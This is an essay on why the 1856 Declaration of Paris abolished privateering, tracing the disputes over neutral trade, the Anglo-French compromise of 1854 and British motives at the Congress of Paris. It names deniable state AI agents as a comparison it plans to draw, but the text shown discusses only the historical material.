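# Why the 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, and whether the same motives would lead states to renounce deniable AI agents

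## Privateering and the rights of neutral traders before 1854

The Declaration of Paris is a short agreement on the law of war at sea. Seven powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire) signed it on 16 April 1856, seventeen days after the treaty that ended the Crimean War. Its first article abolished privateering, in which a state licensed privately owned armed ships to capture enemy merchant ships for profit in wartime. The first question here is why these states gave up an old and cheap weapon. The second is whether the same motives would lead states to renounce deniable AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out hostile operations, with little human direction, for a state that hides its link to them.

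Historians explain the ban differently. Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, reads the Declaration as a deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutral traders in return for the end of privateering. Piggott (1919), in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, thought that British politicians had secretly given away a sound weapon because they were uneasy about their country's conduct in earlier wars. In both accounts the ban was part of a settlement about neutral trade, so an explanation has to start with the long quarrel over that trade.

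### The four articles

A belligerent is a state at war, and a neutral is one that stays out of the war and keeps trading. The Declaration of Paris, formally the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, has four articles.

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." A state that accepts the Declaration may no longer license private ships to make captures.
2. "The neutral flag covers enemy's goods, with the exception of contraband of war." A warship that stops a neutral merchant ship must leave enemy cargo alone, unless the cargo is contraband, meaning goods useful for war on their way to the enemy.
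3. Neutral goods, contraband again excepted, "are not liable to capture under enemy's flag." A neutral merchant who ships goods in an enemy vessel gets them back, even though the captor keeps the vessel.
4. "Blockades, in order to be binding, must be effective." A state cannot close an enemy coast by announcement. It has to keep enough ships there "really to prevent access".

The signatories bound only themselves and any state that joined later.

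### From commission to sale

A privateering voyage began with a letter of marque, a public commission from the state. By the late eighteenth century, according to Crawford's *The Privateering Debate in Revolutionary America* (2011), the letter specified the captain, the ship's name, crew size and armament, and the nation or nations whose ships the holder might take. The owners paid for the vessel and its equipment themselves. In the American War of Independence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025), Congress also required applicants to register and post a bond, and it instructed commanders on how they might attack.

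A privateer's officers stopped merchant ships at sea and searched their papers for evidence of ownership. If the ship and cargo seemed to belong to the enemy, the officers put a small crew aboard and sent the vessel into port. A captured ship or cargo, known as a prize, changed owners only when a prize court (an admiralty court that judged captures) had found the capture lawful. Until then the captors were not supposed to open the cargo, and they had to publish their claim in the newspapers. If the court ruled for them, an official sold the prize. The privateer's owners, officers and crew then divided the proceeds, after costs, in shares they had agreed before sailing.

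Privateers could also seize neutral ships that they suspected of carrying contraband, and a court in the captor's own country then heard the case. *Commerce on Trial* (Helfman, 2011) describes the distrust this caused during the Seven Years' War (1756–63). An English lawyer could argue that British prize courts belonged to the captured as much as to the captor, but the Dutch saw no reason to leave such cases to a British judge and wanted the two governments to settle them by agreement.

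The comparison with AI agents depends on the fact that privateers were openly licensed. The state issued the commission in its own name, and its courts judged the captures. A merchant who lost a ship could learn which government had authorised the capture, and his own government knew where to complain. Helfman notes that some governments agreed to pay damages for what their privateers had done. The Earl of Clarendon, the foreign secretary who had signed the Declaration for Britain, condemned privateers in the UK Parliament on 22 May 1856, saying that they differed from pirates only in having a royal licence. Crawford thinks the comparison with pirates is nonsense, and he has the better legal case, because a captured privateersman had the rights of a prisoner of war, while one who took ships of a nation not named in his commission risked trial as a pirate. A state that sends out a deniable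 AI agent issues no such licence, because it does not want complaints to reach it.

### The British rule and the French rule

A ship and its cargo often had owners from different countries. When one owner was an enemy and the other a neutral, the two largest naval powers in Europe applied opposite rules about what a captor could keep. Britain went by who owned each piece of property, so it took enemy goods from neutral ships and returned neutral goods found on enemy ships. France, from 1778, went by the ship's flag, so it let enemy goods pass on neutral ships and confiscated neutral goods on enemy ships. Piggott remarked that France believed in the first slogan of its rule, "free ships, free goods", and took the benefit of the second, "enemy ships, enemy goods".

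Suppose that Britain and France are both at war with Russia, and that Denmark is neutral. A Danish ship leaves Riga for Amsterdam with hemp that belongs to a Russian merchant. A Russian ship is at sea with grain that belongs to a merchant in Copenhagen. (The hemp is not contraband here, although navies made rope from it, because it is travelling away from the enemy.)

A British cruiser that meets the Danish ship takes the hemp but lets the ship go, and the ship's owner still receives the freight, the fee for carrying the cargo. If the same cruiser meets the Russian ship, it keeps the ship, and the grain goes back to Copenhagen. A French cruiser lets the Danish ship sail on with the hemp, but it takes the Russian ship and everything aboard, including the Danish grain.

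| | Danish ship, Russian hemp | Russian ship, Danish grain |
|---|---|---|
| British rule | Captor takes the hemp; ship goes free with its freight | Captor takes the ship; grain goes back to its owner |
| French rule | Ship and hemp both pass | Captor takes ship and grain |
| Both navies cruising, each by its own rule | Hemp lost if a British cruiser arrives first | Grain lost if a French cruiser arrives first |
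| Declaration of 1856 | Ship and hemp both pass | Captor takes the ship; grain goes back to its owner |

With only one of these navies at sea, the Danes could adapt. The British rule let a Copenhagen merchant send his grain on any ship, and the French rule let a Danish shipowner carry anyone's cargo. With both navies at sea, the British could seize Russian cargo from the Danish ship, and the French could seize the merchant's grain from a Russian one. Only neutral goods in neutral ships remained reasonably secure. Clarendon told the Lords that neutrals would have had no loophole of escape. For the war of 1854, each ally waived the harsher half of its own rule, and articles 2 and 3 of the Declaration later made the milder halves permanent.

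Payment of the freight did not fully compensate the neutral either. The American jurist James Kent, in *Of the General Rights and Duties of Neutral Nations*, wrote that a neutral could carry enemy goods without forfeiting his ship, but risked having his voyage interrupted. Clarendon described to his audience a hypothetical case in which France is at war with the United States and a French cruiser stops a Liverpool ship in the Channel carrying goods consigned to a New York house. The cruiser is too small to take the goods aboard, so it brings the ship into Le Havre to unload. He predicted that all of Britain would protest when its own law was applied to British ships.

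Yet the British rule had the older legal basis. Clarendon conceded that it appeared in the *Consolato del Mare*, a medieval code of sea law. In a letter that Piggott reprints, Thomas Jefferson, as American secretary of state, wrote to the French envoy in 1793 that enemy goods in a friend's ship were lawful prize under the general law, and that "free ships, free goods" held only where nations had agreed to it by treaty.

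Clarendon replied that nations had agreed to the principle by treaty nearly everywhere. He counted 130 engagements among the principal powers over two centuries, all but eleven of which contained the principle, and more than thirty of them were Britain's own. This is weaker evidence than he wanted, because most of the British treaties were with France, Spain and the Netherlands, which Britain fought sixteen times between 1654 and 1793 by his own count. Britain gave up little by promising to respect the French flag while France was neutral if France was usually the enemy. The promise to the Dutch mattered more, since they stayed neutral in the Seven Years' War and held Britain to it.

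### The Rule of 1756, contraband and blockade

In peacetime France reserved its colonial trade for French ships. By 1758, Helfman recounts, the British blockade of French colonial ports had become so tight that France opened this trade to neutrals. Blockades of the period did not always close a port to everyone, and British squadrons kept out French ships and neutrals carrying contraband but let other neutrals through. The Dutch could therefore carry the sugar, coffee and indigo that French ships no longer could, and they had treaties with Britain to protect their ships.

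Britain answered with the Rule of 1756, which barred neutrals from taking up in wartime an enemy trade that had been closed to them in peace. The Naval Review credits the Earl of Hardwicke, a lawyer and politician, with developing the rule, which obstructed French use of Dutch and Spanish ships. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Commercen* (1816) gives two grounds for the rule but leaves open whether they were sound. The first was that an enemy who opened the trade by law did so only under military pressure from its opponent, which a neutral had no right to relieve. The second was that if the enemy had not opened the trade, a neutral who engaged in it had identified himself with the enemy. British practice added the doctrine of continuous voyage, under which a stop at a neutral port did not turn a forbidden voyage into two lawful ones. Penalties were also stiffer than for ordinary carriage of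 enemy goods, where the carrier kept his freight payment. Justice Story, who wrote the opinion in *The Commercen*, listed the enemy's coasting and colonial trade, along with contraband, among the things that forfeited it.

Scholars disagree about how new the rule was. Helfman calls it a revolution in the law of neutrality, whereas Kulsrud held that the principle was as old as the national states. Brinkman (2024), in *Law and Sea Power*, argues that the rule owed as much to strategic as to legal thinking, and a detail in Clarendon's speech supports her. Under the commercial treaty of Utrecht of 1713, Britain and France had each allowed the other's subjects to carry on the colonial trade of its enemies. Britain began to object to such trade when Dutch ships came to the aid of the French islands.

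All sides accepted that a belligerent could take contraband from a neutral, but they disagreed about what counted as contraband. The editors' notes to *To the President of Congress, No. 40*, a letter that the American envoy John Adams sent from Paris in 1780, give the broad definition then current among jurists, which covered arms and ammunition, naval stores, ship timber and sometimes provisions. Treaties often narrowed the list, and the one between Britain and Russia left out naval stores. Such omissions mattered because an enemy that could buy rope and timber from neutrals could still build warships. The Declaration of 1856 did not define contraband. Lord Colchester, who moved a resolution against the Declaration in the Lords, complained of this and pointed out that neutrals would still have to submit to detention and search, because a cruiser had no other way to learn whether a ship carried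 contraband.

A belligerent could also restrict neutral trade by blockade, which took very little effort if a proclamation was enough. Clarendon said that in 1793 Britain and the Dutch declared all French ports blockaded but never sent a ship to enforce it. Napoleon's Berlin Decree of November 1806 declared the British Isles blockaded. Britain replied in 1807 with Orders in Council that first forbade neutrals to trade between ports closed to the British flag, and then declared those ports under total blockade. Even Colchester defended these orders only as retaliation. He did not object to article 4 of the Declaration, because he thought it merely confirmed the existing law.

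### Why Britain defended its rule, and how neutrals resisted

The British case rested on naval superiority. A stronger fleet can drive the enemy's merchant ships off the sea, but this achieves little if the enemy keeps trading by moving its cargoes into Danish or Dutch ships. Colchester added that the enemy's merchant seamen, no longer needed for trade, become free to man its warships. The stronger power loses the means of wearing its opponent down until it asks for peace, and the war lasts longer. The argument was old by 1856. In a despatch that Piggott quotes, George Canning wrote as foreign secretary in the 1820s that England had "braved confederacies and sustained wars" to keep the principle.

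The Armed Neutralities were confederacies of neutral states that threatened to protect their trade by force. Catherine II of Russia began the first in 1780, during the American war. Her declaration, which Adams copied out for Congress, had five articles. Neutral ships could sail freely between the ports and along the coasts of the powers at war. Enemy goods aboard them were exempt from capture, except for contraband, as defined in her treaty with Britain. A port counted as blockaded only if the attacker kept enough ships there to make entry plainly dangerous. The fifth article required prize cases to follow these principles. Catherine ordered a considerable part of her fleet to sea in support. Denmark and Sweden had joined by August, according to American Foreign Relations' *Armed Neutralities*, and the Dutch followed in November. The encyclopedia entry *Armed Neutrality* records that France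 and Spain, which stood to gain, accepted the principles at once.

Britain went on seizing enemy goods. Colchester quoted a report that Catherine called her league an "armed nullity", and in 1793 Russia joined Britain in trying to stop neutral trade with revolutionary France. Russia changed course again in December 1800, when it concluded *The Convention of Naval Armed Neutrality* with Denmark at St Petersburg, and Sweden also took part. This time Britain fought, and its fleet defeated the Danes at Copenhagen in 1801. The Russian emperor Paul died, and Russia agreed that its flag would not protect enemy goods. Colchester told this history to support an argument, but the outcome bears him out. The northern neutrals had combined twice in a generation to impose "free ships, free goods" on Britain, and had failed both times. The rule that enemy goods could be seized from neutral ships remained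 in force, apart from special treaties, until Britain waived it in 1854.

Catherine's declaration already contained the substance of articles 2 and 4 of 1856, on free cargoes and effective blockades, and article 3 was existing British practice. But her declaration did not mention privateers, the subject of article 1. The pressure for the ban must therefore have come at least partly from outside the old neutral programme. Neutral rights and privateering had begun to appear together by 2 January 1854, when Sweden and Denmark announced their neutrality in the approaching war with Russia. In their notes, the Scandinavian kings again claimed security for their ships and the cargoes in them, and also undertook to refuse privateers entry to their ports.

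## The wartime compromise between Britain and France in 1854

When Sweden and Denmark sent out their notes on 2 January 1854, Russia and the Ottoman Empire had been at war since the previous October, and Britain and France were preparing to join on the Ottoman side. The British and French fleets were in the Black Sea within days, and both governments also expected to fight in the Baltic, close to the two Scandinavian kingdoms.

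### The Scandinavian notes and the British reply

The two kings used nearly identical texts, which Piggott reprints. Both kings said they would stay out of the fighting, admit warships to most of their ports and sell both sides any supplies except contraband. They would keep privateers out of their harbours and anchorages. They would also turn away prizes, except in cases of distress, and let nobody condemn or sell them there. In return they expected "all security and all facilities" for their own ships and cargoes in trade with the countries at war, as long as they respected effective blockades. The rules on privateers and prizes mattered in practice because a privateer earned nothing until it had brought its capture into a port and sold it.

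Sweden had been arguing for weeks that a neutral flag should protect a ship's cargo. In December 1853 its foreign minister, Baron Stjerneld, warned the British envoy in Stockholm that Britain would be at war with the United States within six months if it refused. The two kingdoms then also sent their notes to Washington.

The Earl of Clarendon answered on 20 January, expressing satisfaction with the two kingdoms' neutral policy and promising to support their neutral position. He did not mention cargoes, and a month later Stjerneld was still telling the British envoy that Sweden would not press for an explicit answer. Piggott therefore reads too much into the reply in regarding it as the moment when Britain accepted "free ships, free goods". On 16 February, on the advice of the government's lawyers, Clarendon had sent the British consul at Riga a statement of the old law, under which goods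 that a British merchant living in Russia shipped home would be lawful prize, even aboard a neutral ship. So at the end of February, the official British position was still the one that neutrals had complained about for a century.

### The fear of American privateers

Russia had little chance of attacking British trade with its own navy. John Mason, the American minister in Paris, wrote of the allies' "absolute naval supremacy over Russia". American shipowners were better placed to threaten that trade. Clarendon later put the American merchant fleet at 5.3 million tons in 1855, up from about one million in 1812, when Britain and the United States had last gone to war.

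In February 1854 the French government learned that the tsar was seeking Washington's consent to issue Russian letters of marque to American citizens, and it passed the news to London. American law already forbade people in the United States to enlist on foreign privateers, with a penalty of a fine and up to three years in prison. But Mason told the French that his government could not police such a long coast unless the public wanted the law enforced. He suggested that the allies could win that public support by treating neutral trade liberally, because American merchants would then have a safe and profitable business and would help the authorities stop privateers.

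Mason was bargaining, since he had been pressing for neutral rights in Paris at every opportunity, but the incentive he described was real. A shipowner who can carry Russian cargoes without interference has less reason to risk trying to capture British ones, and some reason to report a neighbour who fits out a privateer.

In March Clarendon tried a more direct remedy. He praised certain American treaties to James Buchanan, the American minister in London. Under these treaties, if one party was neutral, any of its citizens who took a privateer's commission against the other party counted as a pirate. William Marcy, the American secretary of state, thought the president would not allow such a clause in any new treaty. Piggott found no record of an American who accepted a Russian commission, but this does not show whether the American law, the closed Scandinavian ports or the better profits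 of ordinary trade was the main obstacle.

### How the allies agreed on one rule

The talks took place mainly in Paris between the French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, and the British ambassador, Lord Cowley. Much of the British correspondence has not survived, so Piggott relied heavily on a memoir that Drouyn read to a French academy in 1868. Drouyn had an interest in presenting himself as the architect of the agreement, but his letters of early 1854, which he printed with the memoir, support the main points of his account.

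Drouyn wanted the two governments to avoid arguing about principles. For the length of the war, each would give up any practice it considered lawful but the other did not. He reasoned that a government can leave a right unused and still claim it, but contradicts itself if it does something it has always called illegal, even briefly.

This argument determined the common rule. Britain could stop taking Russian hemp from Danish ships and still claim the right to take it, but France could not start taking it without contradicting its long-held position that a neutral flag protected the cargo. The positions were reversed for Danish grain on a Russian ship, which France could stop seizing but Britain could not start seizing. The only common rule that forced neither ally to contradict itself was therefore the one under which both seized the least, so they could agree on the most generous rule available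 without being converted to the cause of neutral rights.

Drouyn also had political reasons. He hoped that friendly neutrals might later join the war, and he feared that a return to the old British practice would revive the Armed Neutralities and push the Scandinavians and the Americans towards Russia. Lord Palmerston, home secretary in 1854, gave a similar explanation in Parliament in 1862. According to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, he said Britain had feared driving the United States into an alliance with Russia. He was speaking eight years later, but the letters of 1854 contain the same worry.

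Drouyn recalled that Britain raised the issue of privateering in the talks, proposing that all the maritime powers agree to suppress privateers and treat anyone who carried letters of marque as a pirate. He replied that France agreed privateering should end, but wanted similar progress in other parts of maritime law at the same time. On 2 March 1854, Clarendon wrote to his friend Lord Shaftesbury that he had privately approached France and the United States, since he saw no reason to license "robbery by sea, any more than by land". He was not ready to announce anything because he wanted to combine the change on privateering with one that brought British practice on neutral flags closer to that of other nations. Both foreign ministers therefore already had in mind, before the war began, the exchange that Lemnitzer finds in the treaty of 1856.

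By then British merchants were impatient. Russia's trade with Britain was worth thirteen million pounds a year, ten times its trade with any other country, and much of it was in flax and tallow for which British firms paid in advance. On 13 March, Hansard records, a member of the Commons complained that if the government waited until the Baltic ice broke up, merchants might be "taken by surprise and robbed of property". Four days later Thomas Milner Gibson, a free-trade member, asked the House to have British cruisers leave alone enemy goods on neutral ships. He argued that searching for them would be pointless in this war, because most of the Russian produce at sea no longer belonged to Russians. If he was right, the old rule allowing such goods to be seized would have hurt British buyers more than the enemy.

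### The dispute over the Rule of 1756

On 14 March Cowley gave Drouyn a British draft that moved much closer to the French position. Enemy goods would be safe on neutral ships, and neutral goods on enemy ships. British officers who stopped a neutral vessel would check only its nationality and whether it carried contraband or enemy despatches. Britain would issue no letters of marque and would treat British subjects who accepted them as pirates.

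The draft also contained a clause barring neutrals from the enemy's coasting and colonial trade under the Rule of 1756, which Drouyn rejected. France had protested against the rule for generations, and in its 1778 treaty with the United States it had expressly accepted neutrals' right to carry on such trade. Drouyn also pointed out that the rule would affect the two allies unequally in later wars. Britain now opened its own coasting and colonial trade to foreign ships in peacetime, so no enemy could apply the rule against it, but France still reserved these trades for French ships and could suffer if an enemy did so.

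Drouyn also doubted that the clause would achieve anything. The Baltic coasting trade ran between a few ports, which the fleets could blockade, and the allies already controlled the Black Sea. In Russian America, a single company had a monopoly on trade. If American ships took over that trade, the allies would risk a serious quarrel with Washington over very little. Britain could drop the clause without giving up its doctrine, but France could not proclaim a rule it believed it had no right to apply.

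The two governments also disagreed about wording. The British wanted to say that they were waiving a right, but Drouyn objected that France could not renounce a right whose existence it had always disputed. He would accept two parallel declarations if necessary, but he much preferred a single text, because neutrals would otherwise compare the two and rally to the more generous power. On 27 March he warned that the United States had just offered France a commercial treaty containing the neutral principles, and that France would have no grounds for refusing it if the allies published contradictory doctrines.

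The British cabinet gave way very late. On the morning of Sunday 26 March, the Foreign Office telegraphed Cowley that it did not think it could change the draft further. That evening it telegraphed that it had made alterations that would satisfy France, "though we cannot abandon our principle". Yet on 28 March Cowley was still telling Drouyn that the cabinet had adopted a text with the disputed clause in it, and Drouyn prepared to publish a separate French declaration. By his account, the ministers in London then met again and struck out the clause after a long discussion.

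### The declarations of March 1854

Queen Victoria issued her declaration to the neutrals on 28 March, and the French version appeared on 30 March. She was willing "for the present" to waive part of her rights as a belligerent. She would not seize enemy property on neutral ships or confiscate neutral goods on enemy ships, but she kept the right to seize contraband and enforce effective blockades. She also said it was "not her present intention to issue letters of marque". An Order in Council of 15 April then allowed neutral ships to trade with any Russian port that was not under blockade, which suspended the Rule of 1756 for the duration of the war. Neutral ships could also bring goods into British ports no matter who owned the goods, so British manufacturers could still obtain Russian flax, although British ships could no longer fetch it.

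Drouyn had dropped his objection to the wording so that Britain and France could have a single text. The French emperor now also gave up, "for the present", rights that he claimed under the law of nations, including the right to seize enemy goods from neutral ships. Piggott took this as a French admission that the British rule had been lawful all along, but the evidence for that is thin. The French orders to the fleet of 31 March restated France's old position that the law of nations entitled neutrals to trade freely with belligerents. The allies' practice also remained partly different. If contraband made up three-quarters of a cargo, a French captain could take the ship and everything in it, while under British law the ship normally went free.

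In the notes that accompanied the declarations, the allies pointed out how far they had restricted their own rights. In return, they asked each neutral government, "in the spirit of just reciprocity", to let no Russian privateer arm, take on supplies or bring in prizes at its ports. Sweden and Denmark had already promised much of this. The request mattered most in Washington, where Mason had in effect suggested the same exchange.

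Because Britain and France were superior at sea, giving up their own privateers was the easier part of the bargain for them. They also needed neutral states to deny Russia the use of neutral privateers.

### The American answer

Clarendon had kept the Americans informed throughout. He read the British draft to Buchanan on 16 March and told him that their earlier conversation had helped persuade the cabinet. Buchanan was delighted. He was also surprised that Britain would restore neutral goods found on enemy ships, although this had always been British practice.

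Marcy replied formally on 28 April 1854. He welcomed the declaration but regretted that it covered only one war. He wrote that if Britain and France accepted "free ships, free goods" without conditions, the civilised world would come to recognise it as a general principle. He proposed that the powers join in a declaration to observe it in all future wars. On privateers, he promised only that the United States would enforce its existing laws. He had already told Buchanan in private that the American government was "not prepared to listen to any proposition for a total suppression of privateering".

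The United States then tried to establish the neutral rules through treaties that did not restrict privateering. It signed conventions with Russia on 22 July 1854, the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies on 13 January 1855 and Peru on 22 July 1856, three months after the Declaration of Paris. In each, the parties recognised as "permanent and immutable" the principles that, except for contraband, a neutral flag protects enemy goods and neutral goods are safe on enemy ships. Any other state could join by a formal declaration.

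In *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*, a chapter of a later book (Brother Jonathan was a nickname for the United States), Lemnitzer describes this campaign as an attempt to use maritime law to split the Anglo-French alliance. Drouyn's warning of 27 March shows that it could have had that effect. But in the despatches of April and May 1854 that Piggott reprints, Marcy wrote only about getting the rule into general law, and he expected Britain to agree. He told the American minister in St Petersburg that Britain, having yielded in this war, "would hardly be consistent" if it refused to yield in later ones.

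Britain sounded out the United States about a ban on privateering but won no agreement. When Clarendon raised the subject in March 1854, he did not propose a treaty, but Buchanan reported that this was evidently "his drift". Buchanan admitted that privateers committed abuses, but answered that the United States could not give them up unless the naval powers agreed to stop capturing private property at sea altogether. A merchant lost his ship whether a cruiser or a privateer took it. If privateering alone were abolished, Britain could still send warships into every sea after American merchantmen, while the United States had too few to do the same.

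President Franklin Pierce stated this position publicly in his message to Congress of 4 December 1854. He was replying to Prussia, which had approved the American plan for neutral rights but wanted to add an article renouncing privateering. Pierce said that the leading European navy was at least ten times as large as the American one. Without privateers, an enemy with such a navy could do ten times as much damage to American trade as the United States could do in return, unless the country abandoned its peaceful policy and became a great naval power. Even a second-rank navy would have the advantage, he argued, because American merchant shipping was so widespread and exposed. He compared privateers to volunteers on land, whose services no one expected a country to refuse. If the European powers would also exempt private property from capture by warships, he would "readily meet them upon that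 broad ground".

Pierce was right that anyone who condemns privateers for robbing peaceful merchants has to explain why a navy may rob them. His offer also suited the United States very well, since it would have protected an enormous merchant fleet that had only a small navy to defend it. He noted that the other side had interests too, since the states that most wanted the ban had large navies in proportion to their trade. By the end of 1854 the two sides agreed about neutral goods but were deadlocked over privateers.

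### Why the waiver was hard to take back

Britain was legally free to return to its old rule after the war. The Red Cross note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* describes the 1854 arrangement as a working compromise originally intended for the Crimean War. Some in Parliament wanted to keep it temporary. In July 1854, as Dickens Journals Online records, John Phillimore moved that the relaxation might be justified in this war, but that surrendering the right would be inconsistent with Britain's security and honour. Sir William Molesworth, a member of the cabinet, defended "free ships, free goods" as a principle in reply. The sitting ended without a vote because too few members were present.

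Clarendon defended the Declaration in the UK Parliament on 22 May 1856 and explained why he thought Britain could not return to its old rule. He called it a question of policy, not law. At the start of the war, neutral diplomats had asked him almost daily what Britain would do, and if Britain had kept its rule, it would have stood alone against every other maritime power. Those pressures had not weakened. Neutrals had welcomed the concession, and withdrawing it would now look like a hostile act, above all to the United States.

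Other governments had also made plans that relied on Britain's wartime waiver of its own rules. In a circular of 30 March 1854, Drouyn had told French diplomats in neutral countries that the joint declaration would remain an important precedent after the war. The United States had bound itself by treaty to the same rules as the declaration, and so had Russia, Britain's enemy in the war.

But the history Clarendon gave in the same speech weakens his argument. He conceded that nobody had violated the treaties on "free ships, free goods" more flagrantly than Britain, and said that governments accepted the principle in peacetime and dropped it in the heat of war. If they had so often broken signed treaties, a future cabinet could have withdrawn a temporary waiver. Britain would also no longer need a common rule with France in a war in which France was neutral or an enemy. American pressure was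 the more durable part of his argument, since the United States was likely to be neutral in most European wars.

He also does not show why Britain should bind itself in advance. He gives good reasons for repeating the waiver in the next war, but Britain could have done that while keeping its legal claim and deciding war by war, as Phillimore wanted.

Piggott's answer was that Clarendon had meant the change to be permanent from the start and had hidden this from the public. He relied mainly on the letter to Shaftesbury, in which Clarendon hoped "shortly to settle some change in international law". He added that on 6 March Cowley had suggested that the allies might settle the question "for ever", and that on 17 March Clarendon had promised the Lords a more liberal policy without saying it would end with the war. The Spectator (1919) took a similar view and remarked that Clarendon "did very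 much what he pleased" in so weak a ministry.

The evidence is good for Clarendon himself but much weaker for the government. If Clarendon had been free to do as he pleased, he would not have needed until the last days of March to get rid of the Rule of 1756, and the Foreign Office would not have telegraphed that Britain could not abandon its principle. The cabinet agreed to a waiver "for the present", and most of its members may have meant just that. Clarendon wanted more, but in his letter to Shaftesbury he had tied the concession on neutral flags to the end of privateering. In 1854 he made that concession for one war, but the Americans refused to agree to a ban on privateering.

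## What Britain gave and gained in April 1856

In 1854 Clarendon had hoped to give up Britain's claim to seize enemy goods on neutral ships in return for an end to privateering. Two years later he signed an agreement to do so at the Congress of Paris, which met to end the Crimean War. Clarendon, still foreign secretary but now under Palmerston as prime minister, represented Britain with Lord Cowley. Count Walewski, the French foreign minister, presided. In 1854, when Walewski was ambassador in London, Drouyn de Lhuys had sent him the French arguments about neutral trade to put to Clarendon.

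### From the peace treaty to the Declaration

The delegates signed the peace with Russia on 30 March 1856. On 8 April Walewski proposed that they also adopt uniform rules for treating neutrals in war at sea. Lord Colchester later told the UK Parliament that Walewski had argued that the Congress of Vienna had acted against the slave trade and the Congress of Paris should leave behind a similar reform. Count Orloff of Russia and Count Buol of Austria had not expected this and said they could not discuss it without new instructions.

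The British government already had a text when Walewski made his proposal on 8 April. According to Hansard, the attorney general told the Commons in 1898 that a draft had reached ministers on 7 April and that Queen Victoria had approved it in writing the next day. Another minister said that this draft matched the signed text in its material points (Hansard, 1900). If he was right, the draft included both the ban on privateering and the rules on neutral trade before the congress had discussed either.

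On 11 April, Clarendon wrote privately to Walewski asking for the proposed text on "neutrals and corsaires" (the French word for privateers) before seven that evening, so that he could send it to Palmerston, who was anxious about the wording. "We entirely agree," he wrote, but "we must be careful about words" because Britain was about to permanently adopt a principle that all the English lawyers opposed. He did not explain why Britain agreed, but the letter shows that he regarded the policy as settled and only the drafting as open, and that he was dealing with neutral rights and privateers in a single document.

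Palmerston sent the government's agreement on 13 April, the delegates signed on 16 April, and a further despatch of 18 April approved what Clarendon had done. The despatch of 13 April contradicts a member of the Commons who, according to Hansard, was still describing the signature as unauthorised in 1885. The government did concede that year, in an answer in Hansard, that Clarendon and Cowley had no instructions on the subject, because nobody had contemplated such a declaration when the congress was called.

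Colchester thought the congress had acted with unbecoming speed. He calculated that, allowing for the time it took to consult governments at home, it could scarcely have spent more than two days on the question. But Britain and France had argued over the same rules for weeks in 1854 and had then applied them for two years, which weakens his criticism. Clarendon laid the Declaration before the Lords with the peace treaty on 28 April. According to Hansard, Lord Brougham asked whether it was meant to do away with privateering, and Clarendon confirmed that it was.

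### What Palmerston insisted on

At the congress, Clarendon had made it a condition that the new rules would bind only the states that accepted them, and that a government that refused could not appeal to them. Palmerston made the same demand in his despatch of 13 April and gave his reasons. Later governments refused to publish the despatch. Hansard records that in 1875 a minister described the papers as "of a very confidential character". Piggott finally printed long extracts in 1919.

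Palmerston wanted changes to the preamble, which in Piggott's view had prejudged Britain's conduct in its earlier wars. He also refused to let a few governments claim to be changing the law of nations, which he wrote rested on foundations "wider and deeper than the occasional declaration of a few States". He feared that if Britain accepted such a claim, another group might use the precedent to establish doctrines that Britain strongly opposed. He had some reason to worry, because the Armed Neutralities had twice tried to impose a new maritime law on Britain in much this way.

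He therefore asked the signatories to invite other states to accede, and to record that the rules did not apply between themselves and any state that stayed out. If the Declaration had stated a universal law, an American shipowner could have carried enemy goods past British cruisers while his government went on licensing privateers. Under Palmerston's condition, the United States had to give up privateers before it could claim that protection. On 16 April the delegates also agreed that no state could accept some of the four articles without the rest.

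The despatch is strong evidence of the terms Britain required before it would sign, but weaker evidence of a plan directed at the United States. In these extracts, the reason Palmerston gave was the danger of a precedent, and he mentioned neither the Americans nor their privateers.

### The quarrel with the United States

Britain had two serious disputes with the United States that April. One was over the meaning of the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, in which both countries had promised not to take territory in Central America. Hansard records that on 4 April a member read to the Commons a newspaper copy of a letter from the British minister in Washington about a misunderstanding over Clarendon's offer of arbitration. The other dispute was over British efforts to recruit soldiers in the United States for the Crimean War. On 14 April, two days before the signing in Paris, Palmerston told the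 Commons that the documents he needed to answer Washington had only recently arrived, according to Hansard. Clarendon's despatch on recruiting followed on 30 April. A newspaper report reproduced in Papers Past's *English and Foreign* said people had awaited it with "deep anxiety".

These exchanges do not prove that either government had decided to fight. Both were still sending long arguments, and one had offered arbitration. But Lemnitzer thinks that the British were preparing in Paris for a war they hoped to avoid.

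In *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*, Lemnitzer argues that Britain already faced an American campaign to separate it from France over neutral rights when the prospect of war arose. The British government then considered making its wartime waiver permanent if the United States accepted a ban on privateering. Lemnitzer also finds that the British told the French government about this idea, which led to Walewski's proposal. Britain could then publicly accept the exchange as a French suggestion, although it had privately suggested it first.

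The argument depends on how the Americans would have fought. *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, Hattendorf's (2015) review of Lemnitzer's book, explains that the United States had a small, weak navy but a very large number of merchant ships, which their owners could easily convert into privateers. These ships were together the country's main strategic weapon and could have attacked British trade all over the world. Most other countries had largely forgotten privateering by the 1850s, so a general ban would do them little harm but greatly weaken the Americans. According to Lemnitzer's chapter *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, the new rules were meant first to isolate the Americans and then to force them to accept abolition.

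The date of the draft fits this account, since the British government had it before Walewski spoke, but it does not show which government thought of the exchange first. The case on that point rests on the archives Lemnitzer used in several countries, and Hattendorf, a naval historian, found the argument persuasive. Clarendon's 1854 letter to Shaftesbury is also important because it linked the two concessions privately, to a friend, two years before Clarendon had to defend them.

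A difficulty for this thesis, however, is that Britain made its concession permanent without the American acceptance that had been the condition for offering it. The United States was not at the congress, and it had already refused in 1854 to consider giving up privateers.

### What Britain and France had at stake

Hansard records that in July 1857 a member of the Commons put British merchant shipping at five million tons and British exports at 100 millions. By Clarendon's figures the American merchant fleet was about as large, so both countries had a great deal to lose. But a ban on privateering would favour Britain, as Buchanan had objected in 1854, because its much larger navy could still capture merchant ships. Clarendon added that steam had made privateers more dangerous, because most British trade still went under sail.

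Britain also stood to gain even if the United States never signed. Lord Harrowby, a member of the cabinet, told the Lords that Britain had suffered more from privateering in past wars than it had inflicted. France, the enemy in most of those wars, now renounced privateering. Russia did too, after alarming the allies in 1854 by trying to issue letters of marque to American citizens. If Russia kept to the Declaration, it could not try this again, even if the American government still approved of privateering.

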